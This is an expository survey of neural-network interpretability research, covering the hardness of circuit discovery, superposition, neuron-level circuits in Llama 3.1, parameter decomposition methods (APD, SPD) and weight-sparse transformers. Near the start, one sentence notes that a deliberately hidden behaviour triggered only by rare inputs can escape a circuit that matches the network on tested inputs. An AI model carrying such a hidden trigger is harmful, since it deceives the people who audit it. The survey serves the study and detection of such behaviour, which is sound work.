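One useful kind of circuit is easy to find by deleting neurons one at a time. The full network gives the right output and an empty one doesn't, so some single deletion must break the behaviour. The neurons present just before that deletion form a working circuit with at least one essential neuron, which Adolfi and colleagues call quasi-minimal. The circuit may still contain many unnecessary neurons, and deleting neurons in a different order may produce a different circuit.

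They suggest this helps explain the mixed results of automatic circuit discovery. A common method removes components one at a time, whenever doing so has little effect. This method is suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits, but not the smallest ones. A circuit that matches the network on the tested inputs may also not match it on others, which matters especially if someone has deliberately hidden a behaviour that appears only on rare inputs.

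### Recognizing a slightly blurred simple network

A related question is whether a smaller network could compute exactly the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Proximity to Losslessly Compressible Parameters*, studied this for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons. A neuron in such a network is unnecessary only if it has a zero incoming or outgoing weight, or if its incoming weight and bias equal those of another neuron, possibly with both signs reversed. An efficient procedure can delete or merge all such neurons and is guaranteed to reach the smallest network with the same function.

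Trained weights rarely match exactly, so a more realistic question is whether small changes to the weights would produce a network we could compress. Farrugia-Roberts proved that this question is NP-complete. The problem is hard because the choice of which neurons to merge affects later choices.

Suppose four neurons have the same bias and incoming weights of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3, and we may change each weight by at most 0.05. We can merge the first neuron with the second and the third with the fourth, leaving two neurons. If we start by merging the second and third instead, the first and fourth are too far apart to merge, and three neurons remain. Finding the smallest number of groups is easy here because the neurons differ only in weight, so they are points on a line. When their biases also differ, they are points in a plane, and the problem is hard in general.

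Farrugia-Roberts also gives a fast procedure that greedily merges neurons to find a nearby compressible network, though it may miss a more compressible one. If the procedure succeeds, the original network is provably close to a simpler one, but a simpler network may be nearby even if it fails.

### What worst-case hardness means for trained networks

These worst-case theorems rule out a fast method guaranteed to work on every network, unless all NP-complete problems have fast solutions. The proofs build networks that encode hard puzzles, and training may never produce such networks. Adolfi and colleagues also note that researchers can translate some circuit problems into logical puzzles for which good solvers exist, and Farrugia-Roberts notes that good approximations are often achievable for NP-complete problems.

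Trained networks may also have structure that makes the search easier. A network that used one frequency per neuron for modular addition would be easier to analyse than an arbitrary one, if researchers knew to look for waves. Adolfi and colleagues accept that such structure could help, but argue that the evidence so far is against it for circuit discovery in general. They point to automatic methods that often disagree with each other or find circuits that don't reproduce the network's behaviour. However, Geng and colleagues' results suggest that some of these failures come from the score used to choose circuits, and a faster search wouldn't fix those.

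Computational hardness is a separate problem from having too many explanations. Méloux and co-authors searched the XOR network exhaustively and still found 85 perfect circuits. Conversely, a large network could have exactly one smallest circuit that no practical search would find.

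## How readable are the weights of language models?

A language model has too many weights for anyone to test every possible circuit, so reading it depends on choosing good units. Individual neurons are often poor units because many of them respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons.

### More features than neurons

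*Interpretability in Parameter Space* illustrates superposition with a small network that Elhage and co-authors introduced in 2022. The network compresses five features into two hidden values and is trained to reconstruct them. It computes ReLU(WᵀWx + b), where W has two rows and five columns and b holds the biases. If the features rarely occur together, training often arranges the columns of W like the corners of a regular pentagon.

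Suppose each feature is either absent (0) or present (1), each corner is about 1.20 from the centre, and every bias is −0.447. If only one feature is present, its output is 1.447 − 0.447 = 1. The outputs for the two neighbouring features are 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. The other two get negative numbers, which ReLU turns into 0. The network's output is therefore correct whichever feature is present.

In the pentagon network, the first hidden neuron's weights are 1.20, 0.37, −0.97, −0.97 and 0.37, so it responds to every feature. A network that gave each of the two hidden neurons one feature and ignored the other three would be more readable, but it would be wrong on three of the five inputs. Rotating the hidden layer helped in the copying network, but it doesn't help here because a plane has room for only two perpendicular directions. For the same reason, the singular value decomposition, which reveals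 what a balanced linear network has learned, gives at most two directions instead of five.

The arrangement works only if features rarely occur together. If two features on non-neighbouring corners are both present, the network outputs 0 for each of them and 0.45 for the absent feature between them. Five of the ten possible pairs fail in this way. But most sentences have nothing to do with volcanoes or chess, so such topics can share neurons in a language model and cause few errors. A network that uses its neurons efficiently may therefore be harder to read, neuron by neuron, than a less efficient one.

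### Circuits made of ordinary neurons

Researchers usually respond to superposition by training a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that rewrites a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a long learned list. They then interpret these directions instead of the neurons. However, an SAE reproduces the activations imperfectly, and Barez and colleagues list other problems, including that the learned directions change with the SAE's random initialization.

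Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, tested whether SAEs give smaller circuits than neurons do. They gave Meta's 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model unfinished sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have", not "has". They estimated how much each neuron contributed to the gap between the model's scores for the two verbs. They then kept the neurons that contributed most and set the others to their average activations.

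About 200 of the roughly 459,000 neurons reproduced almost the whole gap. Setting only those 200 to their averages removed almost all of the gap. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller for the same accuracy.

Two changes made the neurons look better than in earlier work. Researchers had usually examined the output of each block of neurons, after a weight matrix has mixed the neurons together. Arora and colleagues instead used the activations before this mixing, which made circuits about 100 times smaller. At that point the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, so the architecture makes the axes special, whereas in the residual stream Adam makes them special. The team also used a more accurate method to estimate each neuron's contribution, which closed the remaining gap with SAEs.

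A circuit with few neurons can still have many connections. When the researchers removed connections among the 1,000 most important neurons, they needed to keep about 100,000 connections to preserve just over 80 percent of the effect.

They also traced how the model names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. Their method selected 257 neurons. From these, they picked 23 with especially meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capitals of other states. Changing the "state" group had no effect on the top answer. In most of 50 such questions, adjusting a single neuron could switch the top answer from the capital to the state.

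Even these hand-picked neurons don't match their groups exactly. One neuron in the "Dallas" group responds mainly to Houston, and one in the "say Austin" group is described as "words ending in 'un'". Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. Their result shows that neurons work about as well as SAE features for finding circuits, but a small circuit made of either may still be hard to understand.

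### Splitting the weights into parts

Researchers use parameter decomposition to look for simple mechanisms in a network's weights, whereas neurons and SAE features describe activations, which are the results of computing with those weights. The method writes the weights as a sum of parts, chosen so that the network needs only a few of them on any one input.

In the pentagon network, W is the sum of five matrices, each of which keeps one column of W and has zeros everywhere else. If only the third feature is present, the third matrix alone gives the right output. Each matrix has rank one and handles one feature, so the matrices are easier to understand than the two neurons.

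*Interpretability in Parameter Space* introduced the first method of this kind, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD). It starts with random parts and repeats these steps:

1. Measure how far the sum of the parts is from the network's actual weights.
2. Run the network on some inputs and use gradients to estimate how much each part contributes to the outputs.
3. Add up only the parts that contribute most, run the network with this sum as its weights, and measure how much the outputs change.
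4. Add a penalty on the singular values of the parts in use, which favours parts with low rank.
5. Adjust all the parts to reduce the total of these three quantities.

Each part is as large as the whole network, so the method needs a lot of memory. The researchers also have to guess in advance how many parts a typical input needs, and the results are very sensitive to this guess.

*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced this guess with random tests. In its method, SPD, each part is a rank-one piece of a single weight matrix. Small extra networks predict how necessary each part is for a given input, as a number g between 0 and 1. Training multiplies each part by a random number between g and 1, so a part with g = 1 stays intact and a part with g = 0 may shrink by any amount. Training penalizes any resulting change in the network's output, and a further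 penalty pushes g towards 0 for as many parts as possible.

The random amounts matter because parts can cancel. Suppose one part adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5. Removing both doesn't change the output, so a simpler test might treat both as unnecessary. Random shrinking usually leaves them unequal, which changes the output. SPD therefore has to count both as necessary.

In principle, this approach can read all four versions of the copying network if many training examples contain only x1 or only x2. In the cancelling version, W1 splits into a part that turns x1 into the hidden pattern (3, 4) and a part that turns x2 into (2, 3). W2 splits into a part that turns (3, 4) into the first output and ignores (2, 3), and a part that turns (2, 3) into the second output and ignores (3, 4). On an example with only x1, the network needs only the first part of each matrix. The identity, rotated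 and spread versions split the same way, with different hidden patterns. But if both inputs are always present, the network always needs all four parts, and nothing favours this split over others.

### Tests on networks with known answers

Researchers first tried both methods on networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The table shows results for networks like the pentagon. "Direction" measures how well the parts line up with the columns of W, where 1 is a perfect match. "Length" is the average length of the parts divided by the average length of the columns.

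| Network | APD: direction, length | SPD: direction, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 hidden values | 0.998, 0.89 | 1.000, 0.99 |
| 40 features, 10 hidden values | 0.996, 0.94 | 1.000, 1.01 |
| 5 features, with an extra identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 0.99 |
| 40 features, with an extra identity matrix | failed | 1.000, 1.03 |

APD found the right directions but made the parts 6 to 11 percent too short. It failed altogether with the extra identity matrix, which passes the hidden values on unchanged. SPD split this matrix into as many rank-one parts as its rank (two in the smaller network). The network needs these parts on almost every input, so they form one mechanism, and the choice of axes within it is arbitrary.

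Another network had to compute 100 functions of the form x + ReLU(x) with only 50 neurons. It spread each function over several neurons and used each neuron for several functions. Both methods split the neurons' input weights into 100 parts, one for each function, although some of APD's parts also helped slightly to compute another function.

The methods disagreed about the output weights. APD split them into about 100 parts, whereas SPD found a single mechanism of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think APD went wrong because it used a badly chosen number of parts per input. However, they had been unsure of the right answer beforehand, so this was not a test against a known answer. SPD also split the output weights into about 100 parts when the penalty on g was too strong, although the outputs then became less accurate.

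Both methods could find mechanisms that spanned two layers. APD made more mistakes on these than on mechanisms in one layer, and it worked poorly on anything deeper. SPD also worked on a three-layer network, but its results in these deeper networks varied with the random starting point.

### From toy networks to a language model

In April 2026, *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* applied a stronger version of SPD to a language model with four layers and 67 million parameters, less than a hundredth the size of Llama 3.1 8B. The new method shrinks the supposedly unnecessary parts at random, but it also searches for the combination of removals that does the most damage and trains the parts to withstand it.

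The researchers decomposed 24 weight matrices, leaving out the ones that translate between tokens and activations. They made 38,912 parts available, and training used about 10,000 of them. On average, the model needed 205 of these at each position in a text. Many parts had recognizable roles. For example, one in the second layer responds to the word "it", and another to newlines and the ends of texts.

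The number of parts in use seems to depend more on the model than on the method's settings. Varying the number of available parts from half to four times the original left the number in use between 6,500 and 7,000, by a slightly different count. By contrast, transcoders, which are similar to SAEs but imitate a layer's computation, kept using more features as more became available.

The decomposition also captures attention behaviour that is spread across heads. Many language models have a head that attends mostly to the previous token. In this model, one part of the query weights and one part of the key weights produce that behaviour in several heads, and removing their interaction removes it from all of them. Even attention matrices with nearly full rank, like OLMo-2's, may have few parts that matter. In the second layer of the 67-million-parameter model, only 15 parts of the 768-by-768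 query matrix were in use.

The parts leave much of the model's ability unexplained. Running the model with only the parts marked as necessary raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12 percent of its training. Removing certain combinations of the supposedly unnecessary parts can also change the model's outputs a great deal. After 20 steps of searching for harmful removals, the outputs differed from the original model's by 0.83 in KL divergence, a standard measure of such differences, and after 320 steps they differed by 40.2.

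To test their understanding, the researchers edited one part by hand so that the model would complete emoticons with a surprised face. The edit worked but had some side effects on other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples worked better and affected other text less. The researchers say they chose this task because the model had a few parts devoted to emoticons, so the edit shows what is possible in a favourable case.

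### When removing a part changes little

All of these methods assess a part by the effect of removing or weakening it, which can mislead if other parts compensate. Bushnaq and colleagues cite 2023 work by McGrath and co-authors on such "self-repair" in language models.

Suppose component A adds 3 to the score of the right answer, and a later component B raises the score to 4 if it is lower. Normally A supplies 3 points and B supplies 1. If we remove A, B supplies all 4 and the score doesn't change, so A looks useless. A method that looks for the fewest necessary parts would keep only B. That explanation is shorter and predicts the score correctly, but it leaves out A, which normally supplies most of the score.

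Some parts of the 67-million-parameter model overlap. Two interactions between query and key parts play mostly the same role in detecting phrases such as "it is", and at least six parts of one weight matrix respond to the first character of an emoticon.

A part can also seem partly redundant when it is only one of several that contribute to a prediction. The model predicts a closing ">" after "<u, v" with a probability of 0.547. Removing one important part lowers this to 0.158, removing another lowers it to 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. If the two parts' contributions to the log-odds of the right answer were additive, removing both would give 0.048. The parts therefore seem to make separate contributions rather than one being a backup for the other. The tests on subsets of 12 neurons in other language models showed a similar additive pattern.

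### Splitting one neuron into several meanings

Another way to deal with neurons that have several meanings is to split each neuron's weights into pieces. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) uses a method called ROTATE to find these pieces without running the model.

A neuron's output weights form a direction in the residual stream. Multiplying this direction by the model's final weight matrix gives each token in the vocabulary a score for how strongly the neuron promotes it. If a neuron promotes only a few related tokens, these scores have high kurtosis, because a few are much larger than the rest. In Llama-2-7B, the typical neuron that earlier researchers had linked to a single concept had higher kurtosis than about 90 percent of random neurons from the same layers.

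ROTATE turns the neuron's direction to increase the kurtosis, with a penalty for moving too far from the original. It then hides the tokens that stand out most and repeats the search, 50 times for each set of weights. Each resulting direction, which the researchers call a channel, should capture one of the neuron's meanings. The rotation applies to one neuron's weights, not to a whole hidden layer as in the copying network.

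The researchers tested 100 random neurons in each of two layers of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-2B-it. They asked a language model to describe each channel and write texts that fit the description. A channel passed if these texts activated the neuron significantly more than other texts did. Depending on the layer, 46 to 71 percent of the channels passed, compared with 33 to 49 percent of directions taken from SAEs and 17 to 25 percent for a random baseline.

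The channels also seem to be separate from each other. In a test where the model puts a neuron's output weights into words, removing a channel from those weights reduced that channel's tokens by 87 to 90 percent, while removing a different channel slightly increased them.

These results suggest that some of the meaning is present in the weights. ROTATE finds the channels without any text, but their descriptions rely partly on texts that activate them. The explanations are also longer, because each set of weights for a neuron can yield dozens of channels. For inputs that strongly activated a neuron, a language model picked the right channel's description from five options 49 to 60 percent of the time, well above the 20 percent expected by chance. Many of the neuron's responses are still unexplained.

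### Training a network to be readable

Researchers can require structure during training instead of searching for it afterward. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), by Leo Gao and co-authors at OpenAI, describes language models trained with most of their weights forced to zero. Each neuron then has few connections, so a person tracing a computation has fewer paths to follow.

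The copying network shows why limiting the number of nonzero weights might succeed where weight decay fails. The identity version has four nonzero weights, the rotated and cancelling versions have eight, and the spread version has 400. The number of nonzero weights separates the identity version from the rotated one, although both have the same sum of squared weights. If training allows only four nonzero weights, every solution has one hidden neuron for each input.

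Gao and co-authors compared sparse models with ordinary dense ones that predicted text about equally well. For each of several simple tasks, they removed as much of each model as they could without stopping it from performing the task. The remaining circuits were on average about 16 times smaller in the sparse models. Removing only the circuit from the full model severely damaged performance on the task. More accurate circuits needed more connections.

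Making weights more readable reduces a model's capability. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) describes weight-sparse models as keeping only some of their ability to model language. The 16-fold figure doesn't measure this reduction, because it compares models that the researchers matched for prediction error.

The 2026 study found that people can explain a substantial share of the individual nonzero weights in sparse models. Together with the zeros, which need no explanation, these make up a large fraction of all the weights. But one weight can take part in many circuits and contribute differently to each, so explaining what it does on one kind of text may not be enough.

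A readable sparse model doesn't necessarily show how a dense model works. The identity version of the copying network computes the same function as the cancelling version, but studying it would not reveal that the cancelling version depends on small differences between large numbers. Sparsity can also affect which algorithm a network learns, or whether it learns one at all. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments on modular addition, networks penalized on the sum of the absolute values of their weights never generalized.

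To connect the two kinds of model, Gao and co-authors trained sparse models alongside an existing dense one and added "bridges", linear maps that translate activations between the models at each layer. Training requires the combined system to predict text well with some layers from the sparse model and others from the dense one. This ties the sparse model to the dense model's intermediate results, a much stricter condition than matching its final outputs. Within a layer, though, the two models could still compute the next result in different ways.

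### Does the structure come from the network or from the search?

One reading of this work is that ordinary training leaves more structure than researchers had feared. Arora and colleagues found small circuits in a model's own neurons, without training a second network to look for them. The decomposition of the 67-million-parameter model used a similar number of parts regardless of how many were available. Avrahamy and colleagues found that the kurtosis of neurons' token scores rises sharply early in an OLMo-2 model's training, so the model learns this pattern.

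These tools may instead find structure because they search for it. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives an extreme example. For each training input, one could invent a part, which is a set of weights that gives the right output on that input. One could then add one more part so that all the parts sum to the model's real weights. Each input would need exactly one part, but the decomposition would be a lookup table that revealed nothing about the model.

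Testing many combinations of removals rules out this lookup table, because the invented parts would interfere with each other whenever some of them remained. But the protection is incomplete if a longer search can still find removals that ruin the output. Researchers also often choose which results to show. The 23 neurons in the Dallas example came from a list of 257, and the emoticon edit used an unusually convenient task.

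The best way to tell the two readings apart is to compare a tool's results with cases where it ought to fail. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps failed such a test because they matched an algorithm perfectly even in language models with random weights. ROTATE did better. When Avrahamy and colleagues tried a standard statistical method that also searches for high kurtosis, its results on Gemma were no better than chance, so high kurtosis alone doesn't guarantee a good score.

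The study of single weights also applied its tests to dense models, including Pythia-70m, an ordinary pretrained language model. Far fewer of their weights had an explanation, so the tests don't find meaning everywhere. The results also suggest that the sparsity constraint is what makes single weights readable in sparse models, and that reading an ordinary model requires units larger than a single weight.
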